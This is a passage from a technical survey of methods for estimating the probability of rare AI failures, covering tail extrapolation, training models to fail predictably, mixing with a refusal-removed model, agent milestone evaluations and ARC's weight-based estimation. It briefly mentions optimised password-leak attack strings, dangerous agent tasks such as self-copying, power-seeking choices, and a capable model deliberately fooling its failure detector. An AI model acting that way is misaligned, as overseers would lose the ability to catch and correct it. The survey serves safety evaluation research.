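Later work on language models builds on Wu and Hilton's 2024 comparison of estimation methods. They took three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and fed them random inputs from eight distributions. For each distribution they picked up to 256 rare tokens and asked how often the model would rank each one first as the next token. They established the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs per model and distribution. They then gave each method about 65,000 runs, too few for direct sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

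Two of the methods used importance sampling. The other two used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculates how much of it lies where the rare token would have the highest score. The simpler version assumes that the gap between the token's score and the highest score roughly follows a normal distribution.

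The more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations of each run into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. It combines the a from every run with the b from every run, so 65,000 real runs yield 4.3 billion synthetic ones. If the token appears only when a and b are both unusual, to about the same degree, a token with probability p turns up after roughly p^(−1/2) real runs instead of 1/p. For p = 10^−9, that is about 32,000 runs instead of a billion. The method assumes that a and b are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

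The table gives the average of the loss described earlier, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. The best constant guess serves as a proxy for direct sampling.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal distribution for the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens independent | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
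| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, and every method did better than the constant, but the errors were still large. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low. Wu and Hilton also rescaled each method's outputs using the known probabilities of the other tokens. An evaluator would not have those probabilities, so the methods would be less accurate in practice.

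When Wu and Hilton gave quadratic logit decomposition many more runs, it improved and then levelled off, but still performed worse than importance sampling. Extra runs reduce random error but not bias, so Wu and Hilton attribute the remaining error to the method's independence assumption.

Extrapolation remains of interest because importance sampling has to find inputs that fail, which can be infeasible. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Searching for an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives the probability of that hash. Estimates derived from a network's weights extend this idea.

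### How many of the highest scores to use

Another approach extrapolates across inputs. Suppose each of n inputs has a severity score, and the system fails when the score exceeds a level t* that none of the n inputs reached. (Here n counts scored inputs, whether or not anyone has verified them.) Let S(t) be the probability that a score exceeds t, so that θ = S(t*). If the upper tail is exponential,

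S(t) = C·e^(−at)

and the logarithm of S is a straight line. The evaluator estimates its slope from the highest scores and extends the line to t*.

Let u be the level that k of the n scores exceed. The estimate is

θ̂ = (k/n)·e^(−â(t* − u))

where 1/â is the average amount by which those k scores exceed u. In an exponential tail these excesses have mean 1/a and standard deviation 1/a, so the average of k of them has a relative standard error of k^(−1/2). A larger k therefore reduces the random error.

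But a larger k also reaches further down into ordinary scores, where the tail is not yet exponential. A common way to describe the departure is

S(t) = C·e^(−at)·(1 + D·e^(−ρat))

where D is a constant and ρ is a positive number that sets how fast the departure fades. Integrating S above u gives the average excess:

(1/a)·[1 − (ρ/(1 + ρ))·D·e^(−ρau)]

apart from smaller terms. At u, a fraction k/n of the scores lie higher, so e^(−au) is proportional to k/n. The relative bias is therefore of order (k/n)^ρ. The best k makes the two errors about equal:

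k^(−1/2) = (k/n)^ρ, so k = n^(2ρ/(2ρ + 1))

and the error at this k is n^(−ρ/(2ρ + 1)).

For ρ = 1, the best k is n^(2/3) and the error is n^(−1/3). With a million scores and all constants set to 1, the errors are as follows.

| Scores used (k) | Random error | Bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
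| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

With a million scores, each error is 0.01 at the best k. If the scores were exactly exponential over their whole range, the evaluator could use all of them and get an error of 0.001, which is the usual n^(−1/2). Otherwise the error shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so reaching 0.001 takes a billion scores.

Extrapolation works less well for some tails. The normal distribution is one example, because ln S falls roughly as the square of the score, so the line keeps getting steeper. The curvature shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(n/k) (the case ρ = 0), so collecting more scores hardly helps.

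These are errors in the slope, and extending the line magnifies them. The relative error in θ is about the relative error in the slope times ln(k/(nθ)). For θ = 10^−8 and k/n = 0.01, the multiplier is 13.8, so a 1% error in the slope becomes a 14% error in the estimate. Direct counting with a million inputs would have a relative standard error of 1,000%. Extrapolation therefore has a much smaller error, provided the tail stays on the line from about one in a million, where the evaluator's data run out, down to one in a hundred million.

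### Forecasts from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues applied this idea to language models. They define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a randomly generated answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has an elicitation probability. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is about −3 for p = 10^−9 and 4.6 for p = 0.99. Then they fit a straight line to the logarithm of S for the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how high the scores would go in a larger set of queries.

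The method assumes that the tail is straight on this scale, that the evaluation set is large enough to reach the straight part, and that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a straight tail, including an analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, but they present these as intuition rather than proof.

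They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models. For most experiments, they calculated the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword from the model's token probabilities, without using a judge. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, which is like setting k = n.

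They addressed doubts about the assumption by checking the forecasts against much larger held-out sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

They also forecast how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a threshold that evaluation queries had rarely or never reached. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. For the averaged columns, they combined the forecasts from many random evaluation sets of the same size before calculating the error.

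| Evaluation queries | Top ten, single | Top ten, averaged | Normal fit, single | Normal fit, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 3.31 | 3.07 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 3.46 | 3.20 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 3.80 | 3.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 4.04 | 3.93 |

Averaging many forecasts cancels random error but not bias, so comparing the error of a single forecast with that of the average shows how much of each there is. With the top-ten fit, a single forecast from 1,000 queries is typically off by a factor of about 6, and the average of many forecasts by a factor of about 2.3, so roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale is random. The normal fit uses a hundred times as many scores but is off by a factor of about 10,000 with or without averaging, so nearly all of its error is bias.

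The top-ten error barely falls as the evaluation set grows, and the derivation above suggests why. With k fixed at ten, the slope has a relative standard error of about 32% however large n is. Extending the line to events a hundred times rarer turns this into an error of about a factor of four. Using more than ten scores from the larger sets would reduce this noise but could increase bias.

Jones and colleagues ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a keyword for the substance. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the evaluation set would not rise. When a deployment query passed 50% but no evaluation query had, the forecasts predicted it 75% of the time.

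They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Forecasts of how often this would happen were off by a factor of about 11 on average.

These checks are good evidence that the tail of one set of queries predicts the tail of a larger set from the same generator. But the larger sets were not real deployments and were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model.

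### Failure modes absent from the evaluation set

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show mathematically that the top-ten method is biased even when the tail is exactly exponential. Least squares treats the scores as exact and their ranks as noisy, but here the ranks are fixed and the scores vary. The fitted line is therefore too flat, and its forecasts are too high on average.

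The size of this bias depends only on k and on how far the evaluator extrapolates. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the forecast is on average 2.1/a above the true one-in-N score, where N is the number of deployment inputs. In an exponential tail, only about one input in 8N scores that high. Simulations with a million trials for each ratio agreed with the theory. The bias may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low, which is the safer direction.

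A curved tail also biases the forecast, making it too high if the true tail falls faster than an exponential and too low if it falls more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at four scores on real chatbot conversations, including answer length and toxicity, and found that the shape of the tail varied a good deal with the score and the size of the evaluation set. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a method that worked for one behaviour will work for another.

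The most dangerous error comes from a failure mode that the evaluation set happens to miss. Suppose a fraction ε of inputs belong to this mode, and that deployment has R times as many inputs as the n in the evaluation set. The probability that the mode is absent from evaluation but present in deployment is

(1 − ε)^n·[1 − (1 − ε)^(Rn)] ≈ e^(−nε)·(1 − e^(−Rnε))

With 1,000 evaluation inputs and 100,000 in deployment, a mode that makes up one input in 22,000 will be missing from the evaluation about 95% of the time. The fitted line then describes only the ordinary failures. If the missing mode produces higher scores, the forecast is too low by the difference, and this error can't be detected from the evaluation scores even if they fit a straight line.

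More evaluation inputs help here only once nε is around 1 or more, at which point the evaluator can expect to see the mode directly.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the estimator. During training, they repeatedly split a pool of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They use the evaluation set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecasts.

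Training can make a model's failures easier to predict by making them more likely. In one illustrative run, the model was supposed to keep a password secret. Before training, the line predicted about a 35% chance of a leak on the worst prompt, but the actual figure was 93%. After training, both were 98%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on an input.

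The main password experiment used the model Qwen3-0.6B. For each password, six of the 1,870 prompts were attack strings optimised against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained several. Training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold on passwords held out from training. Training directly against leaks, or rescaling the forecasts without changing the model, reduced it less than 20-fold. Both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely, but training for predictability changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations over a hundred times less than training against leaks did.

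The benefit was much smaller in an eight-billion-parameter model. The squared error fell by a factor of only about 1.4 over three runs, and the typical forecast was still off by a factor of about nine.

A second experiment used a small navigation game in which 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, so most evaluation sets of 96 layouts contained no trap layouts. Training for predictability reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about as much as direct training did. After a further rescaling of the forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold for predictability training and 26-fold for direct training.

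In both experiments, the training pools contained the same kind of rare failure as the test, although the test used new passwords and layouts. The results therefore show that training can help with a rare failure mode that the developer already knows about and can generate. Neither experiment tested a failure mode that nobody has thought of, where the forecast is most likely to mislead.

### Following a path from a less safe model

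Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a different trend, the change in the rate of harmful answers between Qwen 3 4B and a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse. At each token, they mix the two models' output scores, giving weight α to the original and 1 − α to the altered copy. Harmful answers are common at α = 0 and as rare as in the original at α = 1.

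Pernice and Aranguri measure the rate of harmful answers at several values of α, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend it to α = 1. They use only values of α where the rate is below 50%. They observed the linear relationship empirically and say that it may break down in other settings.

The mathematics of mixing gives no reason for it to be exact. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of one particular answer under the altered copy and the original. Under the mixture its probability p satisfies

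ln p = (1 − α)·ln p₀ + α·ln p₁ − Σ ln Z

where each Z is the factor that makes the token probabilities at one step add up to 1. The first two terms are a straight line in α. But ln Z is a convex function of α, so subtracting it makes the curve bend downwards, and a line fitted at lower values of α overshoots at α = 1. The rate of harmful answers adds up many such answers. As α rises, the ones whose probability falls most slowly make up more of the total, which bends the curve the other way. The two effects may roughly cancel, but nothing guarantees it, and the bias could have either sign.

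Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on standard harmful prompts for which the original model gave no harmful answer in 100 attempts. They divided these into prompts with at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts and prompts with none, using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Their method separated the two groups better than importance sampling did, and as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers.

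The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random prompt from the second. It depends only on the ranking, so it would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too high. The experiment is good evidence that the method needs fewer answers to find the riskier prompts, but it doesn't establish that the estimated probabilities are accurate.

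The fitting procedure gives some reason to doubt the extrapolation. It uses at most 100 answers at each value of α and stops when it finds a value with no harmful ones. The lowest rate it can include is therefore 1%, and the line must be extrapolated from there to rates around one in 100,000. A value of α with a true rate of 0.3% enters the fit only if its sample includes a harmful answer, and its recorded rate is then at least 1%. This tends to flatten the line and raise the estimate.

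The comparison with importance sampling is also less decisive than it looks. Pernice and Aranguri used the fully altered copy as the proposal, whereas Angell and colleagues got their 10-to-20-fold gain after tuning theirs. More answers also make importance sampling with full coverage more accurate, but they don't remove the error that a curved trend causes in extrapolation.

### Rare successes by agents

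Evaluators also extrapolate when the failure they are worried about is an AI agent completing a dangerous task, such as copying itself to another computer, and the agent almost never succeeds. Phuong and colleagues proposed two methods for this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). In the milestone method, evaluators divide the task into stages, start the agent from a prepared state at each one, and multiply the success rates. In the expert best-of-N method, a person chooses among N actions proposed by the agent, and evaluators scale down the success rate to allow for the help.

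Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, found that the milestone and expert methods both reduce variance compared with direct sampling but introduce bias. Both underestimated success rates, which is worse than overestimating them when the capability is dangerous. The milestone method did so on many real-world tasks, and the expert method did so on every task and by a larger margin.

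The milestone method resembles splitting, which also multiplies the probabilities of successive stages. But splitting starts each stage from states the system has reached, while the milestone method starts from a prepared state. An agent working by itself might reach a milestone in a state that makes the next stage easier or harder than the prepared one does, or it might skip the milestone altogether.

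*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) discusses a result from Phuong and colleagues for a task with four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Using uniform priors for the four success rates, Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the probability of completing the task. Forty full attempts without a success, analysed the same way, would give an upper limit of about 8.6%, which is over 200 times higher. Since neither model passed any milestone, the smaller upper limit comes from assuming that the four stages have separate success rates that multiply, and the data do not test that assumption.

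Højmark and colleagues attribute the expert method's error to the factor that scales down the success rate. Suppose an evaluator divides by N for every choice the expert makes, as if only one of the N proposals could have led to success. If three of the ten proposals at each of five steps would have worked, the estimate is too low by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

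## Computing the probability from the network's weights

The methods described so far run the system and draw conclusions from its outputs. An evaluator who has the network's weights can also try to calculate the failure probability from them, even if no sampled input causes a failure. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to do this for a powerful AI model. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, use that structure to estimate quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate.

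A calculation from the weights draws no random samples, so repeating it on the same network gives the same answer. Its error is therefore all bias and no variance. Evaluators can judge the accuracy of direct counting from the scatter among repeated runs, but they need some other reason to trust this calculation.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center believes that, for any network, an estimator that uses the network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. It also expects such an estimator to do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

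The reasoning is that a pattern too strong to be a coincidence must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits, and a simple argument suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is about 49%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. An estimator could instead use the cause of the difference. For example, if only the first ten bits affect the output, running the circuit once on each of their 1,024 combinations gives the exact rate.

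With time for only 512 runs, the estimator can check 512 combinations and assume that half of the others give 1. Its typical error is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The gain is small because the unchecked outputs have no pattern, so the Center claims only that an estimator can match sampling in general.

The formal statement compares the estimator with 1/ε² random samples, where ε sets the required accuracy. Let c be a context, such as the topic of a conversation, and let μ(c) be the network's average output over random inputs in that context. If the output is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, μ(c) is the failure probability. The estimator receives the weights, the context and an explanation of the network's structure, and returns an estimate G(c). According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has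 an explanation at most a constant multiple of their length, such that for every ε:

computing time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the network

average of (G(c) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average variance of a single output

Both averages are over random contexts. The estimator must also be mechanistic, which means roughly that it deduces its answer from the network's structure. If it runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, it can count those hundred results, but it can't extrapolate to other inputs unless the explanation gives a reason to.

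An earlier version of the principle had no contexts, so the explanation could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. With a context of 100 bits, there are about 10^30 averages, one for each context, far too many to write down in an explanation roughly as large as the network. A useful explanation therefore has to describe how the network works.

The squared-error condition is weak when failures are rare. Suppose θ is 10^−6 in every context and ε² is 1/1,000. The condition then allows a typical error of about 32 times θ, so an estimator that always returns zero would satisfy it. That estimator would continue to satisfy it until 1/ε² reaches about a million, which is when random sampling would start to find failures. Matching sampling would therefore be of little use for catastrophic failures. The Center also expects estimators to do much better than sampling on trained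 networks, and its plan depends on this, but the principle does not guarantee it.

### Three rare conditions

The Center illustrates the possible gain with a simple example. Suppose researchers learn from a detector's internals that it reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and learn from the model that the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is

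10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

Finding one catastrophe by direct sampling would take about 10^18 samples. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

Three million samples, a million for each condition, give only a rough answer, because each condition occurs once per million samples on average. About three times in four, at least one of the three counts is zero, which makes their product zero. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 900 million samples, still far fewer than the 10^20 that direct counting would need.

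If the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10^−6, a trillion times the estimate. More samples would only bring the estimate closer to 10^−18.

A much weaker dependence also makes the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three conditions through a shared cause, and the conditions are otherwise independent. The true probability is then about 10^−9, a billion times the estimate. But the shared cause accounts for only a thousandth of the occurrences of each condition, and the correlation between any two conditions is 0.001. An evaluator would need about a billion random inputs to see the shared cause once, as many as it takes to see a catastrophe directly. Evidence of independence therefore has to come from the network's structure and rule out even very rare shared causes.

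### Passing distributions through a network

The Center's best-developed estimator is cumulant propagation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied it to multilayer perceptrons in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and passes each result through an activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues estimated the average output over normally distributed inputs for networks with random, untrained weights.

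Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure skewness, including joint skewness among two or three variables. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from normal.

The calculation starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance. Multiplying by the first weight matrix, W, changes the means from μ to Wμ and the covariance matrix from Σ to WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. Third-order cumulants transform similarly, with three copies of W. This step is exact, so it adds no error.

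The activation function comes next, and here the calculation has to approximate. The simplest approach treats the incoming values as jointly normal. If a value has mean 0 and variance 1, ReLU gives it a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. For two such values with covariance r, the covariance after ReLU is

r/4 + r²/(4π) + smaller terms

Cumulant propagation keeps only the first few terms of such series. With r = 0.1, the first term gives 0.0250, and the full series gives 0.0258. The algorithm passes the new means and covariances to the next layer, repeats both steps until it reaches the output, and returns the output's mean.

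In a wide network, the covariance between two different values is usually small, so dropping the later terms adds little error. A value's covariance with itself is its variance, which is not small, and the first term alone would give 0.25 instead of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

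A second truncation drops all cumulants above some order K. A network of width 256 has 256 means per layer, about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, 2.8 million third-order cumulants and 183 million fourth-order ones, so no practical calculation can track them all. With K = 2, the algorithm treats every layer's incoming values as exactly normal.

Estimating the probability from only the mean and variance can cause substantial errors for rare events. A normal value that has passed through ReLU has a skewness of 1.64. The sum of 256 such independent values has a skewness of only 0.10 and looks almost normal. Yet this sum exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations with a probability of about 0.0020, compared with 0.00135 for a normal variable. The estimate based on the mean and variance is therefore about a third too low, and the relative error grows further out in the tail.

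### Results for wide random networks

For a network of width w with a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation up to order K has a mean squared error of order w^(−K), averaged over random choices of the weights. Their fastest version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order w/ε², while random sampling takes time of order w²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/w², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/w. They expect a similar result for ReLU but have not proved it.

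The rates apply as networks get wider. On a fixed network, random sampling converges to the right answer as the number of samples grows, but there is no proof that cumulant propagation does so as K grows. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimates worse.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, reports tests on ReLU networks of width 256. With four hidden layers, the best algorithms in some cases matched sampling's mean squared error with less than a hundredth of the floating-point operations. The table shows how the advantage depends on depth.

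| Hidden layers | Faster versions of cumulant propagation compared with random sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

Wu and colleagues obtained the reference values from about 17 billion random samples per network. They also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly, but it improved on random sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

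Cumulant propagation compares less favorably with sampling in running time than in operation counts. Measured by running time, it often did worse than sampling, though it still did better with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to inefficient code and expect that further work on the code would remove most of it.

### Low probabilities

In a separate test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the final output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. This made the average output the probability of a rare event. The networks again had width 256 and four hidden layers, counting the threshold as the last.

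Cumulant propagation with K = 3 used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. Its relative error stayed below 30% at probabilities of about 1.8 × 10^−6, a hundred times lower than 1/5,695. At that probability, a direct count of 5,695 samples has a relative standard error of about 1,000%, and reducing it to 30% would take about six million samples. Cumulant propagation outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of around 2 × 10^−8. Below that, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

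One alternative used activation extrapolation with a normal distribution fitted to samples of the final value. Another also estimated the third-order cumulants from samples. This did better, but not as well as calculating them from the weights. The weight-based method's advantage over the normal fit therefore came partly from including skewness and partly from calculating it more accurately than sampling could.

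This is the strongest evidence so far that reading the weights helps estimate the probability of rare events. But each relative error is an average over a group of networks, so the error on a single network could be larger. The event was also very simple, since it depended on one number crossing a threshold in an untrained network.

### Deep networks and trained networks

Cumulant propagation gets less accurate as networks get deeper, because each layer receives approximate cumulants and adds errors of its own. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/w)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their experiments roughly support this. When K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight. The error of random sampling does not grow with depth.

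Training can cause a more basic problem by making some of the discarded cumulants important, in which case the approximation may fail even in a wide, shallow network. Suppose a network fails when four internal switches are all on, and each switch is on half the time. If the switches are independent, the network fails on one input in 16. If training has linked them so that the number of switches on is always even, it fails on one input in eight, and if the number is always odd, it never fails. Any three switches are independent in all three cases, so the cumulants up to third order are the same, and an estimator that uses only those cumulants gives the same estimate each time.

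The Center hopes to solve this by giving the estimator advice about which higher-order cumulants to track and updating that advice at each training step. In the example, the advice would identify the link among the four switches.

In a small-scale test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using their current method, cumulant propagation, to calculate the average error that training should reduce. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random samples. They suggest that bias may be one reason. A systematic error can keep pushing the weights in the same direction, while random errors partly cancel over successive training steps.

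The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that good estimators are hard to design even for tiny trained networks. AlgZoo, the Center's 2026 collection of such networks, contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that learned simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

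### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 the Center and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on cumulant propagation. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate its average outputs within a fixed number of operations. The score depends mainly on the mean squared error, with a bonus for using fewer operations than the limit. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but the Center said at the launch that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

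The first main phase used much deeper networks than Wu and colleagues had tested. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the phase's networks had a width of 256 and a depth of 32, and the budget was 2.72 × 10^11 operations, enough to run a network about 65,000 times.

Contestants used sampling, analysis and combinations of the two. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a sampling entry that paired each random input with its negative and adjusted the sample so that its covariances matched the true ones. *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* describes an entry that, instead of sampling, used a model trained to predict how the statistics of the values change from layer to layer. The table compares these contestants' reported errors with the error of covariance propagation (cumulant propagation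 with K = 2).

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 8.4 × 10^−5 |
| Learned propagation, no sampling | 1.5 × 10^−5 |
| Sampling with matched covariances | 4.2 × 10^−6 |

The sampling entry had a twentieth of the squared error of covariance propagation, but it used about 43 billion operations to run the network, whereas covariance propagation needs about 4 billion by Wu and colleagues' formula. The squared error of sampling is inversely proportional to computation, so with equal computation its advantage would be less than twofold. But sampling can use the rest of the compute budget to reduce its error, and covariance propagation can't, because its error is bias. The next step in reducing that bias would be to include third-order cumulants, which by the same formulas would exceed the whole budget at this depth.

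*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (2026), by a contestant using the name skibidi toilet, combines an exact calculation with numerical integration. In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling the input doubles the output. The average output is therefore a known constant, which accounts for the input's length, multiplied by an average over all input directions. Only the average over directions needs a numerical estimate.

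These are contestants' own accounts of the first phase. AIcrowd bases the final ranking on a second phase, where it runs each team's chosen entry on networks that contestants have not seen. The first-phase errors suggest that sampling is hard to beat at a depth of 32, which fits the known weakness of cumulant propagation in deep networks. The errors do not show which method is better for rare failures, because contestants estimate average outputs, which are much easier to estimate by sampling than the probabilities of rare failures.

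### Objections and replies

Nobody can fully test the matching sampling principle while "mechanistic" has no formal definition. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to find a measurable substitute. They conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a small margin. To measure this, they added up the squared errors over ever larger computing budgets. For random sampling, the squared errors are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum grows without limit. An estimator that improves slightly faster can have a finite sum.

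Hilton and colleagues found estimators with a finite sum for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general conjecture. They checked it with Lean, software that verifies proofs, and now think the main version of the conjecture is very likely false. They argue that the counterexample does not apply to the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to match sampling, and that it lowers their confidence in the principle only a little. Their argument is logically reasonable, but the principle still has no formal substitute for "mechanistic", and the evidence for it comes from special cases. The finite-sum measure had another weakness, because quasi-Monte Carlo, a form of sampling, often has a finite sum too.

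A good explanation of a network might also exist without anyone being able to find it. To address this, the Center proposes a second version of the principle, also unproven, in which an algorithm observes training and builds the explanation along the way. The algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training itself, the total time would double, which the Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

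The estimator does not have to verify the explanation in either version. The Center argues that verification is unnecessary because a solution to the second version would guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. A guarantee of average accuracy may not be enough for catastrophic failures. In the example of the three rare conditions, one false claim of independence made the estimate a trillion times too low, and the estimator would have no way to detect the error.

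The calculation also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues could use a normal distribution, but real requests to an AI system are not normally distributed. The Center suggests including a generative model that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. The estimate would then apply to the inputs this model generates, and any difference between them and real requests would add bias.

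Even a perfect calculation would give only the rate at which the detector reports failures, which includes false alarms and leaves out missed failures. The Center is more concerned about missed failures, because a capable model might deliberately fool its detector. It hopes to work out why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, and then flag any input where the detector reports none for an unusual reason. If this worked, it would find failures that the detector misses, but it would not remove false alarms.

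## When a faster convergence rate is possible

Calculating a failure probability from a network's weights involves no sampling, so it has no sampling error. The sampling methods described so far reduce the constant in the error but leave its rate at n^(−1/2), and extrapolation from the highest scores usually converges more slowly than that. Some estimators converge faster than n^(−1/2). This is consistent with the lower bound derived earlier for pass-or-fail results, because that bound covers only estimators that ignore which input produced each result.

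Removing an estimator's bias can improve a slow convergence rate to n^(−1/2) at best, because the sampling error remains. The rate can be faster than n^(−1/2) if the estimator removes variance, but only under conditions that evaluations of AI systems rarely meet.

### Removing bias from a local estimate

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with a given set of features. As before, let r be a case's true failure probability given its features. The best guess for that case is the likelier outcome, which is wrong with probability min(r, 1 − r), so the Bayes error is

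E[min(r, 1 − r)]

In the running case, r is below one half for every input, so the most accurate classifier never flags anything, and the Bayes error equals θ. When r is above one half for some inputs, the evaluator has to learn whether r is above or below one half for each input, which is much harder than learning an overall rate.

Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019), in *Learning to Benchmark*, start with a local estimator. Around each case they draw a ball of radius ε and count how many cases of each class lie inside. The ratio of the counts estimates how much likelier one class is than the other at that point, and averaging a function of this ratio over all the cases gives the Bayes error. With n labelled cases and d features, the variance is of order 1/n, but the bias is of order

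ε^γ + 1/(n·ε^d)

where γ, at most 1, describes how smoothly the two classes vary. A large ball blurs real differences between neighbouring points, while a small one contains too few cases to give a reliable ratio. The two terms are equal when ε = n^(−1/(γ + d)), which makes the bias n^(−γ/(γ + d)).

For γ = 1 and one feature, the bias shrinks as n^(−1/2), as fast as the random error. With ten features it shrinks as n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2,048 times as many cases.

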